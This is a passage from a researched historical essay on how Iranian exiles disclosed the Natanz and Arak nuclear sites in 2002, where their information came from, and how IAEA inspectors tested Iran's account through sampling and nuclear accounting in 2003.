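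The IAEA and then the press were told about Natanz and Arak within about two months, which suggests a shared source. But both were large building sites that became harder to hide as work went on, so two groups looking for secret nuclear projects in 2002 could easily have found both independently.

A deliberate American leak is also hard to believe. The NCRI was on the terrorist list, supporting it was a crime, and the FBI was gathering evidence against it that summer. An official could have acted alone, or a foreign government that had seen the American findings could have passed them on. By then the information had also reached Vienna, where more people could have leaked it.

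### The claim that Israel supplied the exiles

Israel had a better motive than the United States for using the exiles. ProPublica, the American investigative newsroom, reports that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, made Iran its top priority in 1993. Israel wanted other governments to take the programme seriously, and an announcement by Iranians would not point to its spies as the source. Unlike the United States, Israel also had no terrorist listing of the exiles' group to work around.

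Many writers have claimed that it did so. Militarist Monitor's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop* and Porter's article collect most of the early versions. These include articles by the American reporters Connie Bruck and Seymour Hersh and by two journalists at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and a 2007 book by the Israeli journalist Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar. The Christian Science Monitor repeated the claim in its timeline, as did ProPublica in 2025.

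| Where it appeared | Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Bruck, *The New Yorker*, 2006 | Shahriar Ahy, adviser to the monarchist leader Reza Pahlavi | "A friendly government" gave the details of Natanz to more than one exile group |
| Hersh | An unnamed IAEA official | The information came from Israeli intelligence |
| *Der Spiegel* | Two of its journalists; Porter gives no source for them | Israeli intelligence gave the exiles the locations |
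| Melman and Javedanfar, 2007 | Unnamed "very senior" Israeli intelligence officials | Israel knew about Natanz a full year before the press conference |
| The same book | Unnamed American, British and Israeli officials | Western intelligence reaches the IAEA through exile groups, especially the NCRI |
| The Christian Science Monitor | Nobody named | It is "widely believed" that Israel passed on the evidence |
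| ProPublica, 2025 | Unnamed Israeli officials | The Mossad found Natanz in 2000 and tipped off an exile group |

Ahy is the only named source in the table, but he would not say which government he meant. Many readers have assumed Israel, though the phrase could cover others. He also advised Pahlavi, the late shah's son, whose claim to lead the opposition rivals the MEK's, so Ahy had an interest in playing down the MEK's best-known achievement. His account is still worth considering because he said the information had gone to several groups, "not only the mujahideen". Others could check that claim, and Ahy could have known it at first hand if the monarchists were among those groups.

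It is harder to tell how Hersh's source, an IAEA official, would have known where the exiles got their information. An IAEA official might know what governments had told the agency, but would not ordinarily know what they had told exiles. A government may have explained the arrangement to the official, or the official may have been repeating talk in Vienna.

People often merge two different claims in the 2007 book. One group of officials told Melman and Javedanfar that Israel had known about Natanz since about August 2001 and had kept quiet to protect its informants. Other officials, interviewed in 2005, described a general practice of "laundering" intelligence by passing it to the IAEA through exile groups. Porter combined the two claims and wrote that the laundered information "clearly" included the locations of Natanz and Arak. That is a reasonable guess, but the passages he quotes do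 not establish it. The practice that officials described in 2005 could have begun after the exiles' success in 2002 showed how well such disclosures worked.

The practice also does not fit well with Hibbs's report. If the United States had already given the IAEA the coordinates in June 2002, nobody needed the exiles to tell the agency the locations in August. An Israeli tip would make more sense as a way to publicize the sites, since the American briefing was confidential.

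ProPublica's report, the most direct of the three accounts, says that in 2000 the Mossad discovered an enrichment plant under construction near Natanz and tipped off a dissident group, which went public two years later. The reporters interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, all anonymous, mainly about Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. They don't specify which of the ten spoke about the tip or whether any had been involved in it.

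Kurdistan24's *Report Details Israeli Use of Iranian Dissidents in Covert War* (2025) attributes the newer account to Melman and Dan Raviv. The two most detailed Israeli accounts, published eighteen years apart, therefore share an author and could share sources. In 2007, Melman's sources said Israel had known for a year before the press conference; according to the 2025 account, it had known for two. The newer claim, that the Mossad found the plant in 2000, is hard to reconcile with Iran Watch, which dates the start of construction to 2001, although it fits Jafarzadeh's statement that the builders had started in 2000. Memories may have changed over a quarter of a century, and retired spies have reason to date a success earlier.

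ProPublica's sources also described Mossad operatives walking around Natanz in double-soled shoes that collected dust for testing. They must have done this later, because the tests showed that centrifuges were enriching uranium, and no centrifuges were running at Natanz in 2002.

Porter offers some evidence that Israel and the MEK were in contact before 2002. He cites a friendly 1995 interview with a senior NCRI official by two analysts whom he links to the pro-Israel lobby. He also cites a rival exile group's statement that Israel had helped the NCRI broadcast into Iran from Paris, and an Israeli diplomat who told *The New Yorker* that Israel had found the MEK "useful". The interview proves very little because the analysts were not Israeli officials. The diplomat's comment is stronger evidence, but he refused to elaborate. Porter also needed the connection for his larger argument that Israel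 forged a later set of documents about Iranian weapons work and used the MEK to deliver them.

Michael Rubin, a harsh critic of the MEK who worked on Iran at the Pentagon, takes a position somewhere in between. In Middle East Forum's *The Incredible Disappearing Mujahidin al-Khalq*, he accepts that the group was the first to expose Natanz publicly. He thinks foreign intelligence services, most likely Israel's or Saudi Arabia's, probably use the group's announcements to publish findings without being identified as the source. But he writes that this applies "especially now", so the claim is weaker for 2002.

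In response, the exiles point to their network. In 2007 Jafarzadeh attributed the NCRI's nuclear disclosures to it and mentioned no foreign help. The group has also rejected another alleged link with covert operations in Iran. Iran International's *Exiled opposition group denies role in assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists* (2025) reports the group's denial that the MEK had any part in the killings of two Iranian nuclear scientists. The group calls the allegations "pure lies" spread by Iranian intelligence. The denial does not address the Natanz information.

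An Israeli tip is therefore plausible, and more plausible than an official American leak. People in different positions support this account, including an Iranian monarchist and an IAEA official as well as the Israelis. But it rests on no document or named participant, and some of these people may have been repeating each other.

### What the mistakes and the local details suggest

Because the testimony is so thin, the content of the exiles' briefing is important evidence. The exiles described Natanz as a fuel production plant, which Lewis reads as a typical second-hand error. He is right that it was second-hand, but information passed from a builder to his cousin would be second-hand too. The mistake does suggest that nobody gave the exiles a full intelligence briefing. American analysts strongly suspected enrichment by the summer of 2002, but the exiles did not use the word in their briefing.

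A foreign service might have deliberately kept it from the exiles, just as the IAEA got only part of what the Americans had. The service could have given them a location without explaining its interest, because the explanation might expose a source in a supply company or in Iran's atomic energy organisation. The missing word is therefore strong evidence against a complete hand-over, but it hardly weakens the case for a short tip.

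Jafarzadeh's description of the location also hints at his source. He placed Natanz by an old road and a nearby village, as a local person would, whereas the IAEA reportedly received coordinates. Anyone with a map could have converted one into the other, so this is weak evidence.

The gossip is more revealing, because a foreign intelligence service would have had little use for the quarrel between the atomic energy organisation and the governor's office in Kashan, or for the story of the deputy governor who could not get through the gate. It would have had even less reason to risk an agent by passing such stories on. People learn such things by telephoning a relative in a government office, which is close to what Rouhani said the MEK had done.

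Jafarzadeh reported that former prime minister Mousavi had visited the site in early August, no more than two weeks before the press conference. If he did, the exiles had a source who was still reporting that month, and they could not have been relying entirely on a file leaked in June. But nobody has confirmed the visit, and the exiles could have embellished their account to impress reporters. The project's cover story is uncertain too. Jafarzadeh said the project was disguised as a scheme to hold back the desert, while Rouhani mentioned a wheat silo. Iran may have used both stories, or one of the two men may have been wrong.

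The company names point less clearly to the MEK as the source. Hibbs's sources said that the American analysts relied partly on information about Iran's purchases, and anyone tracking those purchases would have come across front companies and their directors. An insider in the atomic energy organisation would have known them too. A foreign service could have supplied these names more easily than anything else in the briefing.

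Jafarzadeh's own lists omit Natanz and its company, Kala-Electric, which may be another clue to where the information came from. Perhaps the exiles had an older file that already covered Arak, and added Natanz and the company late, from a different source. The claims about a friendly government and about the Mossad's tip both concern Natanz in particular. This is only a guess, and careless editing would explain the omissions just as well, but the information about the two sites need not have come from the same source.

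A mixed origin fits the evidence best. An outside source, quite possibly Israel, may have told the exiles about something worth seeing near Natanz. The MEK's contacts could then have visited, taken photographs and made telephone calls, learning construction details and local gossip but not what the halls were for. This would explain the visits Rouhani described, the Israeli claims of credit, and why the exiles' disclosure didn't mention centrifuges.

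The next most likely account is the exiles' own, in which they had no outside tip. Local people could easily notice two large pits beside a road, and almost all the testimony against this version is anonymous. The least likely account is that a foreign service wrote the whole briefing and the exiles read it out. The service would have had to invent or collect a good deal of village talk, then leave out the most important fact about the site.

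### What would settle the question

Written records almost certainly exist that would show when each party learned of the sites. An American intelligence assessment from 2001 or early 2002 that named Natanz would confirm what Tenet and Hibbs's sources said. The unclassified reports sent to the US Congress before August 2002 don't confirm it. Lewis quotes one warning that Iran was using its civilian programme to justify acquiring technology suited to making weapons material, but the passage names no site. He expected the full story to come out only in his readers' grandchildren's time, when the files are declassified.

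The IAEA's role should be easier to establish, and without exposing any spies. If its staff examined commercial satellite photographs of Natanz in the summer of 2002, someone must have ordered or downloaded them. If that happened before 14 August, the agency knew where to look before the exiles made the site public.

To learn who told the exiles, historians would need the exiles' own records. The MEK could publish, with dates, the first reports it received from Kashan or the photographs that Rouhani said its people had taken. It may have good reason to refuse while anyone who helped is still living in Iran. The FBI may also hold useful papers, because it searched the house in Falls Church in December 2001, eight months before the press conference. If Natanz or Kala-Electric appears in what the agents took, the exiles were investigating at about the same time as the American analysts, and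 half a year before anyone is said to have briefed the IAEA.

Ahy's claim that a friendly government approached several exile groups offers another test, because some of the people approached would have had no loyalty to the MEK or reason to protect its reputation. One of them could say who came, when, and what they brought. A named Israeli officer with a dated record of a meeting would be stronger evidence, but would not prove that the exiles first learned of Natanz at that meeting.

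## Whether the press conference brought the inspectors to Natanz

The press conference may have brought the inspectors to Natanz even if several governments knew about the site before the exiles did. Iran did not have to admit anyone to Natanz or Arak in 2002, so knowing where a plant was did not give the IAEA access to it. It is harder to say whether the inspectors would have reached Natanz by February 2003 if the exiles had kept quiet.

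### A question in September and two postponements

At first the announcement had little visible effect. State Department spokesman Philip Reeker would not comment on it that day because it involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*.

A month later Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, that Iran would build nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts within two decades. He added that such a project needed early planning for the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to managing the spent fuel. ElBaradei met him during the conference and asked about Natanz and Arak. Aghazadeh gave him some information about Iran's plans and agreed that ElBaradei could visit both sites with safeguards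 experts before the end of the year.

According to the IAEA, the first visit was planned for October 2002. Iran postponed it, then postponed a second visit due in the week of 12 December. The Associated Press reported that ElBaradei told reporters the Iranians had given two reasons: President Mohammad Khatami would be abroad, and "they need some time to prepare". Yet an IAEA official told the Arms Control Association in early January that Tehran had given no reason, though the official may not have known. Preparing could have meant arranging a tour or clearing things away, and nobody outside Iran could tell which.

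### How the institute found and read the sites

While the agency waited, the Institute for Science and International Security was looking for the sites itself. In *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) explain that they started from the exiles' "crude geographical information" and searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, a company that sells satellite photographs. The exiles had given a road, a village and a distance from Kashan, which narrowed the search to a small area. The archive held a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002, a month after the press conference.

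The institute identified the heavy water plant at Arak from the photograph alone, and its website showed other heavy water plants for comparison. For Natanz, it relied on the photograph and on unnamed "other sources". It concluded that the site "possibly" had an enrichment plant, most likely one using centrifuges, and that the plant did not appear to be running.

In March 2003, Albright and Hinderstein gave their interpretation of the buildings. By then they also had a picture from February. Two underground halls each measured about 190 by 170 metres, and a smaller underground building beside them would provide services to both. The vehicle tunnel seemed shaped to protect the halls from a direct bomb hit, so the builders probably expected an air attack. Above ground, six large buildings stood inside a security fence. Their roofs had no skylights or exhausts, and each pair shared an air-conditioning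 system. Albright and Hinderstein thought Iran would assemble and test the centrifuges in this area.

They then estimated the plant's capacity. The two halls had a combined floor area of about 60,000 square metres, and a centrifuge needs roughly one square metre, so the halls could hold about 50,000 machines. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Each machine could do up to five units a year, for a total of up to 250,000. Aghazadeh's 6,000 megawatts of reactors would need about 600,000 units a year, so the plant was not too big for its stated purpose. But three nuclear weapons a year would take only about 10,000 units, or 4% of the plant's capacity.

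This calculation came after ElBaradei's visit. By then Iran had already given the IAEA a similar figure, so the calculation was at best a check on it. In December the Institute for Science and International Security had been much more cautious. Large buried halls could have had other uses, and it's hard to know how much the analysts could have concluded from the photograph alone. The institute credited its findings partly to "confidential sources". Some of these may have been officials who knew the American findings, since Hibbs found such officials willing to talk that month.

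### The December accusations and the February visit

CNN broadcast the pictures on 12 December 2002, the day the institute published its report. The next day State Department spokesman Richard Boucher accused Iran of building "a secret underground site where it could produce fissile material", meaning material for a bomb. He also said that Washington had discussed the two sites with allies and the IAEA, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran’s Nuclear Program (Excerpts)* (2002). Voice of America's *State Department* (2002) adds that Washington had known of the sites for some months.

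Reeker had refused to discuss the sites in August. By December, Boucher could describe the buried halls from photographs anyone could buy, without revealing what American satellites or informants had found. The exiles' directions had led the institute to these photographs, which allowed the US government to accuse Iran openly.

Boucher said Iran had "repeatedly rebuffed" the IAEA's requests for access. Corey Hinderstein of the institute was more careful, saying in CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002) that the Iranians had not refused but "keep putting it off". She thought the delays mainly showed bad faith.

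Iran's government gave inconsistent answers. Its spokesman, Abdollah Ramezanzadeh, said that Natanz was "not under the ground", which was false. Foreign Minister Kamal Kharrazi said on 14 December that Iran would invite the inspectors to both sites, and argued a month later that nobody could conceal such places. Russia, which was building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, defended Iran. Its atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, said there was "no proof they have violated anything", according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). He was right about Natanz and Arak, where Iran had not yet missed a deadline.

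Khatami announced on television on 9 February that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Kashan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Mining Uranium, Greatly Expanding Nuclear Facilities*. The inspectors therefore knew Iran's stated purpose for Natanz before they arrived.

ElBaradei went to Natanz on the first day of his trip. The IAEA's report of June 2003 dates the visit to 21–22 February and its November report to 20–21 February. The June dates look more reliable, because Dawn's *Iran refuses to allow nuclear inspections* puts his arrival on a Friday, which was the 21st. According to UN News' *In Iran, IAEA chief sees uranium enrichment facility under construction* (2003), he planned to stay until Sunday. He was expected to go to Arak but did not.

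### Whether the inspectors would have come anyway

The exiles' best evidence that their press conference brought the inspectors to Natanz comes from the IAEA. In its June 2003 report to its governing board, the agency wrote that ElBaradei had asked Aghazadeh about sites "reported in the media in August 2002", and did not mention any intelligence. Because ElBaradei's source was a press conference, Aghazadeh could not demand that he reveal it. In November 2003 the Congressional Research Service judged that exile groups had a mixed record for accuracy, but that their revelations had given the agency "leverage to investigate".

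The agency gave a different impression in December 2002, when ElBaradei denied being surprised. In The Irish Times' *Iran denies hidden nuclear plants*, his spokesman Mark Gwozdecky said that the agency knew about the facilities and that Iran had invited inspectors after announcing its nuclear plans in September. By this account, the visit grew out of ordinary dealings between Iran and the agency and owed little to the exiles.

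The agency had a reason to give each version. Citing newspapers in a formal report protects any government that has passed on secrets, and in December the agency would have looked negligent if it had learned of an enrichment plant from television. Both statements could still be true, because ElBaradei could have known about Natanz since June but needed the August news reports before he could ask about it.

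In a third statement, *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors (Excerpts)*, ElBaradei (2003) told the board in March that the information about Iran's facilities "came to our knowledge last September". He can't have first heard of the sites then, because they had been in the news since August. He most likely meant the date on which Iran officially informed the agency, so the statement probably doesn't contradict the claim that he knew in June.

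No visit is known to have resulted from the private American briefing alone, but this is weaker evidence for the exiles' case than it seems, because by Hibbs's dates the agency had received the briefing only about two months before the exiles spoke. Aghazadeh and ElBaradei would have been together at the General Conference in September anyway, and ElBaradei may already have intended to raise Natanz there. The Arms Control Association found it unclear when the agency had first decided to visit.

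Washington could also have kept pressing Iran privately, and to some extent it did. According to the headline of Hibbs's article, which Lewis cites on Arms Control Wonk, American officials in October 2002 briefed the Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Secretary of State Colin Powell later credited American prompting for what the inspectors found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Making Nuclear Advances, U.S. Says*. Powell was then arguing that inspectors could not be trusted to find hidden weapons in Iraq, so it suited him to say that American intelligence had been ahead of the IAEA.

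The CNN broadcast did not produce the February date for the visit, because the institute's report of 12 December already gave February as the expected month. Iran had postponed the visit twice despite private pressure and did not postpone it again after the broadcast, so publicity may have worked better, but at most by making a third postponement more embarrassing. Iran also had another reason to cooperate that winter, because the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and President Bush had named Iran alongside Iraq in his "axis of evil". The Los Angeles Times linked Iran's new openness to Washington's focus on weapons of mass destruction. Because both pressures were growing at the same time, nobody can cleanly separate their effects on a single visit.

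The smaller plant at Natanz was due to start up in June 2003, so the old 180-day rule required Iran to give the agency the plant's design around the end of 2002. If Iran had obeyed, the agency would have officially learned of the plant just four or five months after the exiles spoke, and could then have asked to inspect it.

But there is little reason to think Iran would have obeyed. The IAEA reported in November 2003 that when Iran declared its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in 2000, it told the agency that the UF6 produced there would go abroad for enrichment. Iran changed this account only after it had declared Natanz. Even under public scrutiny, it did not submit preliminary design information for Natanz until May 2003, a month before it began feeding UF6 into centrifuges there.

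The press conference probably brought the inspectors to Natanz sooner. It let ElBaradei ask about the site openly, and it led to the pictures that made further delay awkward for Iran. It may have brought the visit forward by only a few months, though. The Americans were already watching the site and telling more governments about it, so Iran could hardly have kept such a large plant secret for much longer. Without the exiles, a first visit later in 2003 seems more likely than no visit at all.

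### What Iran did with the six months

ElBaradei arrived 191 days after the press conference, and Iran kept building throughout. Albright and Hinderstein compared the September and February pictures and saw that the smaller underground building had gained a roof, new small buildings had gone up, and the roads had fresh paving. Cranes and cement trucks were at work on top of the two main halls.

The delay did little harm to the inspection at Natanz, because Iran could not move or disguise two halls of that size. It may even have helped the inspectors. In October they might have found mostly empty buildings, as one official feared. By February, according to Albright and Hinderstein, about 160 centrifuges were running without uranium in the pilot plant. The Washington Institute reports that the IAEA's team was surprised to find them, along with parts for 1,000 more. Iran said only that it had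 installed casings.

The delay mattered more at places the exiles had not yet named. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran later told the agency that it had run laser enrichment experiments, which use finely tuned light to pick out uranium-235, at Lashkar Ab'ad from October 2002 to January 2003. The experiments began about two months after the press conference, while Iran was putting off the agency's visit, so the exposure of two sites did not deter Iran from undeclared work at a third.

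The timing looks suspicious because similar experiments at a site in Tehran ended in October 2002, just as those at Lashkar Ab'ad began. Iran may have moved the work out of the capital before inspectors came, or it may have been following an older plan, since it had set up the Lashkar Ab'ad plant in 2000. The experiments at Lashkar Ab'ad stopped about a month before ElBaradei arrived, and again there is no evidence of whether they were finished or Iran stopped them as a precaution.

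The press conference by itself caused neither Iran's undeclared laser work, which was under way years earlier, nor the six-month wait before inspectors visited Natanz. The wait occurred because the safeguards agreement let Iran decide when to open the site. Iran could have postponed the visit in the same way if ElBaradei had requested it based on a secret American briefing.

### Going public or telling the agency quietly

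The press conference gave Iran only about a month more warning about Natanz than a confidential tip would have. ElBaradei had no right to arrive unannounced, so he had to ask Aghazadeh for a visit, and from then on Iran knew he was interested. The usual argument for a confidential tip is that a government that sees its secret site on the news can clean up, move equipment or prepare a story before anyone arrives. A tip would have been much more useful if the agency could have entered an undeclared site at short notice.

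The agency's questions could also warn Iran. On 26 February 2003 the agency sent Iran a confidential list that included questions about lasers. Iran dismantled the equipment at Lashkar Ab'ad in May, and the exiles did not announce that site until 27 May. So Iran probably acted before the announcement, and the agency's questions are at least as likely a cause as the announcement.

A public announcement brings far more pressure than a confidential briefing, because people other than the inspectors can act on it. After the exiles' press conference, a private institute bought photographs, a television network broadcast them and the US government made a formal accusation. In January 2003 a member of Britain's House of Lords asked ministers why ElBaradei's visit had not taken place, and was told that Iran had asked for the postponement (Hansard, 2003). A confidential briefing could have led to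 none of this unless somebody leaked it. The agency could have kept asking to visit, and Iran could have kept postponing, without the public hearing of it.

The pressure built slowly, however. Few people outside the field paid attention until December, when pictures of the sites drew wider notice. The exile group's claims were easy to ignore, particularly because the group was on the US terrorist list. Later announcements led to quicker access, once the agency's board was pressing Iran to cooperate. Inspectors reached Lashkar Ab'ad in August 2003, less than 14 weeks after the exiles had named it, and visited the Kolahdouz industrial complex in October, about 13 weeks after the exiles named it in July.

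The agency's quiet enquiries produced evidence of a breach, which the press conference had not. China confirmed that it had sent uranium to Iran, but only after repeated enquiries. Iran then admitted that it had received 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it. The exiles' August briefing had not mentioned this uranium, and satellites could not have seen it. But Iran admitted receiving it only during ElBaradei's February visit, which the publicity had helped to bring about.

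The warning may have done much more harm to the inspection of a small site, Kala-Electric's workshop. By naming the company in August 2002, the exiles told Iran that somebody had connected it with Natanz, six months before the agency asked to see the workshop. The agency's reports do not give the month in 2002 when Iran moved its centrifuge research out. The announcement could not have prompted the move if it came before 14 August, but if it came afterwards, the exiles may have given Iran those six months to remove the evidence of its secret centrifuge tests. The agency might have done better to receive the name in private, although Iran could still have refused access, and did alter the workshop before letting inspectors take samples.

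## How the inspectors tested Iran's account in 2003

When ElBaradei visited Tehran in February 2003, Iranian officials gave the IAEA its first official account of the enrichment programme. They said that work on centrifuges had begun in 1997, that their engineers had relied on published papers, patents and computer simulations, and that nobody in Iran had put uranium into a centrifuge. Over the following months they added that Iran had not tested the hardest chemical steps of uranium conversion, even in a laboratory, and had not used lasers to enrich uranium. By 10 November, when the IAEA completed its third written report of the year, Iran had withdrawn all of these statements.

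The inspectors still had few rights outside declared sites, so they had little chance of seeing undeclared work as it happened. They weighed cylinders, dissolved samples of waste, took swipe samples from walls and asked other governments about their sales to Iran. When a result did not fit Iran's account, they asked the Iranians to explain it, and Iran usually gave a new account some weeks later.

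### The machines at Natanz

Iran had broken no rule by building the Natanz plants, but their size made the rest of its account hard to believe. Few governments would build a factory for 50,000 centrifuges of a type they had never tested with the gas the machines were meant to process. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association (2003) that Washington and the IAEA both thought Iran might have tested centrifuges with nuclear material elsewhere. An IAEA official confirmed that secret tests of that kind would violate the safeguards agreement (Kerr, 2003, *U.S. Levels Accusations Against Iranian Weapons Programs*).

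The State Department official also said that ElBaradei had seen about 164 centrifuges running in a cascade. This was probably a misunderstanding, and the official may have mistaken a planned cascade for a working one. The drawings that Iran gave the IAEA in August included a design for a cascade of 164 machines, and the agency reported that Iran was still finishing installing the cascade in October.

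The day before ElBaradei's trip began, the exiles' National Council of Resistance of Iran published *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (2003), which describes a small building for testing centrifuges at Natanz, hidden among warehouses. According to the exiles, officials planned to lock its doors during the inspection and pass it off as another warehouse. Natanz did have a smaller test plant with centrifuges in it, but Iran declared the plant and showed it to ElBaradei. Either the plan to hide it never existed or Iran dropped it, perhaps because the exiles had just made it public.

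### The uranium from 1991

The first proof of a breach came from China, which confirmed the 1991 uranium shipment shortly before the February visit. The agency did not name the supplier in its reports, but a US official identified it to Kerr. The 1.8 tonnes that Iran then acknowledged consisted of about 1,000 kilograms of UF6, 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), the compound from which UF6 is made, and 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide, the usual material for reactor fuel. Iran was keeping the material at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, which it had never declared.

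Nothing in the exiles' briefings had pointed to this uranium. The agency did not report what prompted it to ask China, so a government may have given it a private lead.

The shipment gave the inspectors something definite to check. Until then they had only a general suspicion that Iran must have tested its centrifuges. Now they knew that Iran had owned a tonne of the gas that centrifuges use, and the supplier had confirmed the shipment. They could weigh what was left and compare it with Iran's claims about what had become of the gas.

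Iran said it had turned most of the UF4 into uranium metal, which puzzled the inspectors from the start because none of its existing or planned reactors used metal fuel. In July Iran replied that in the early 1990s it had not known which kind of reactor it would build, and that one candidate, the British Magnox type, used metal fuel. It added that the metal could also shield against radiation. The inspectors kept asking, and in October Iran conceded that it had also wanted the metal for enriching uranium with lasers.

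### The missing 1.9 kilograms

Iran said it had not used any of the imported UF6, and in February it showed the inspectors one large cylinder and two small ones. When the inspectors returned in March to verify the contents, they noticed that one of the small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said that the valves on both small cylinders had leaked and that 1.9 kilograms of gas were missing. In April they said they had noticed the leaks only a year before. By August, according to the IAEA, they were also blaming summer temperatures of up to 55°C where the cylinders had been stored.

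The heat made Iran's account more plausible. UF6 is a solid at room temperature and turns directly into gas at about 56°C, so a hot storeroom and a faulty valve could in principle have let some escape. But escaping UF6 reacts with moisture in the air and leaves traces of uranium behind. On 18 August the inspectors took samples from the places where Iran said the cylinders had stood, to check for these traces.

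The missing UF6 was less than 0.2% of the shipment. It contained about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, including about nine grams of uranium-235, and a bomb takes many kilograms of uranium-235. But testing a few centrifuges takes only a small amount of gas, which can be reused. A US official told Kerr in May that missing material "might suggest" a violation. By then the inspectors had known of the shortfall for about two months.

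The IAEA disputed on technical grounds Iran's claim that the missing 1.9 kilograms of gas had leaked through valves, and Iran withdrew the claim in October. It admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002, and said the gas was now inside the dismantled test equipment, which it had moved to Natanz. According to the IAEA, the state authorities had blamed the valves to try to conceal the tests.

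This was ordinary nuclear accounting, and it worked unusually well, but only because Iran had already admitted to the shipment. If the supplier had said nothing, Iran could have hidden all three cylinders, and the inspectors could not have weighed them.

### What the centrifuge experts concluded

A team of centrifuge specialists visited Iran from 7 to 11 June to ask how its engineers had developed centrifuges this far without using uranium. They focused on two numbers a designer needs. One is the enrichment factor, which compares the share of uranium-235 in the gas leaving a centrifuge with the share in the gas going in. The other measures how much separation the machine achieves. Engineers normally measure both by running gas through the machine. The Iranians said they had taken their numbers from an original drawing and worked out the rest from published theory.

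The experts asked to see the drawing. Iran produced redrawn copies in August and showed the drawings themselves only in early October.

After the June visit the team reached two conclusions, which the IAEA published in August. The first was that the machines at Natanz were recognisably an early European design, so Iran had not invented them. The second was that nobody could have brought the technology to that level from open sources and simulations alone, without testing it on UF6. This second conclusion was a judgement based on other countries' experience. A very gifted team might have been an exception, but Iran offered no evidence that it had one.

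Iran changed its account of the centrifuge design first. In August its officials said that the government had decided to start the programme in 1985, twelve years earlier than they had claimed, and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Iran had also bought about 2,000 components abroad. Many early machines had crashed, which the officials blamed on poor-quality parts. They still denied ever having used UF6.

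Iran's account of other gases also kept changing. Before August, Iran had said it spun rotors both with and without an inert gas, which does not react chemically and can stand in for UF6 in early tests. In August it said it had used no inert gas either. In October it told the agency that it had first tested centrifuges with xenon, an inert gas, in 1998, and then with UF6 from 1999. The last of these tests had enriched uranium from the natural 0.7% uranium-235 to 1.2%.

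In early October, Iranian officials told the inspectors that Iran had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric. In fact, Iran had stored them elsewhere in Tehran, and at the end of the month it let the agency's experts examine them at Natanz. The inspectors also interviewed the man who had run the research from 1992 to 2001. There were no detailed technical reports or accounts of the nuclear material, but he showed the inspectors his personal notebooks. When the IAEA reported in November, it had not yet verified the uranium held in the equipment, so the 1.2% figure still rested mainly on Iran's word.

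### How a wipe can reveal enrichment

People who work with uranium nearly always leave some of it behind. When a little UF6 leaks from a pipe, it forms specks of a solid uranium compound, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on floors, ledges and machinery. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with clean cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to laboratories in several countries. Technicians search the dust for specks that contain uranium, then use a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, to compare the amounts of uranium-235 and uranium-238 in each one. Each speck contains billions of uranium atoms, enough to give a useful ratio.

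Measuring the specks one by one is important because an average could hide an enriched speck. Suppose a cloth picks up one speck of uranium enriched to 60% and a thousand specks of natural uranium, all the same size. The average would be below 0.8% uranium-235, barely different from natural uranium, but measuring each speck separately would reveal the enriched one.

A speck of uranium keeps the enrichment level of the material it came from, however long it stays in a room. But inspectors cannot tell from that level who enriched the uranium or when the speck arrived.

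In March the inspectors began taking baseline samples at Natanz. Inspectors take such samples before the operator brings uranium into a plant, so that they can later tell old traces from new ones. Iran insisted that no nuclear material had entered the pilot plant before the sampling began. On 11 June the agency told Iran that samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch stray UF6 before it reaches the vacuum pumps, contained particles of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The particles did not match anything in Iran's declared stock.

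On 19 June, the agency's board asked Iran not to put uranium into the pilot plant until it had resolved the open questions. Six days later, Iran fed UF6 into its first centrifuge there. Iran could not attribute the enriched uranium particles to these tests, because the inspectors had taken their baseline samples before the tests began and the tests used natural uranium.

Later samples from Natanz gave more varied results than the agency would have expected if one batch of contaminated equipment were the whole explanation. By August the laboratories had found two types of HEU, and by November at least two more, as well as natural uranium and low enriched uranium (LEU). The casings of different centrifuges also carried different traces. The agency therefore asked Iran whether the casings had different manufacturing histories.

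### The Kalaye workshop

The inspectors took nearly six months to get samples from the Kalaye Electric workshop. Iran first let them in during March, but officials kept one building shut, saying that they used it for storage and had no keys. The inspectors had seen the whole workshop by the end of May, but Iran still had not let them take samples.

In his opening statement to the board on 16 June, quoted in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Increases Pressure On Iran Over Nuclear Inspections* (2003), ElBaradei publicly called on Iran to allow sampling at "the particular location where allegations about enrichment activities exist". Iran refused again in July, saying it needed time to propose a comprehensive solution to all the enrichment questions. Later that month it offered a timetable, and the agency replied with four tasks for its August visit, including taking samples at Kalaye Electric.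 The inspectors wiped surfaces there for samples between 9 and 12 August.

By then the workshop had changed considerably since the inspectors' earlier visits. The Iranians said they were turning a storage building into a laboratory. That may have been true, but the IAEA warned in its August report that the work might make the sampling less accurate, and so make it harder to establish what had gone on there.

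The laboratories still found particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, and the agency told Iran so on 16 September. Neither matched anything Iran had declared. Builders can replace floors and repaint walls, but removing every particle from drains, ducts and cracks is hard, and inspectors need only a few. Finding nothing would have meant much less, because inspectors could not have known whether the workshop had never held enriched uranium or had been cleaned.

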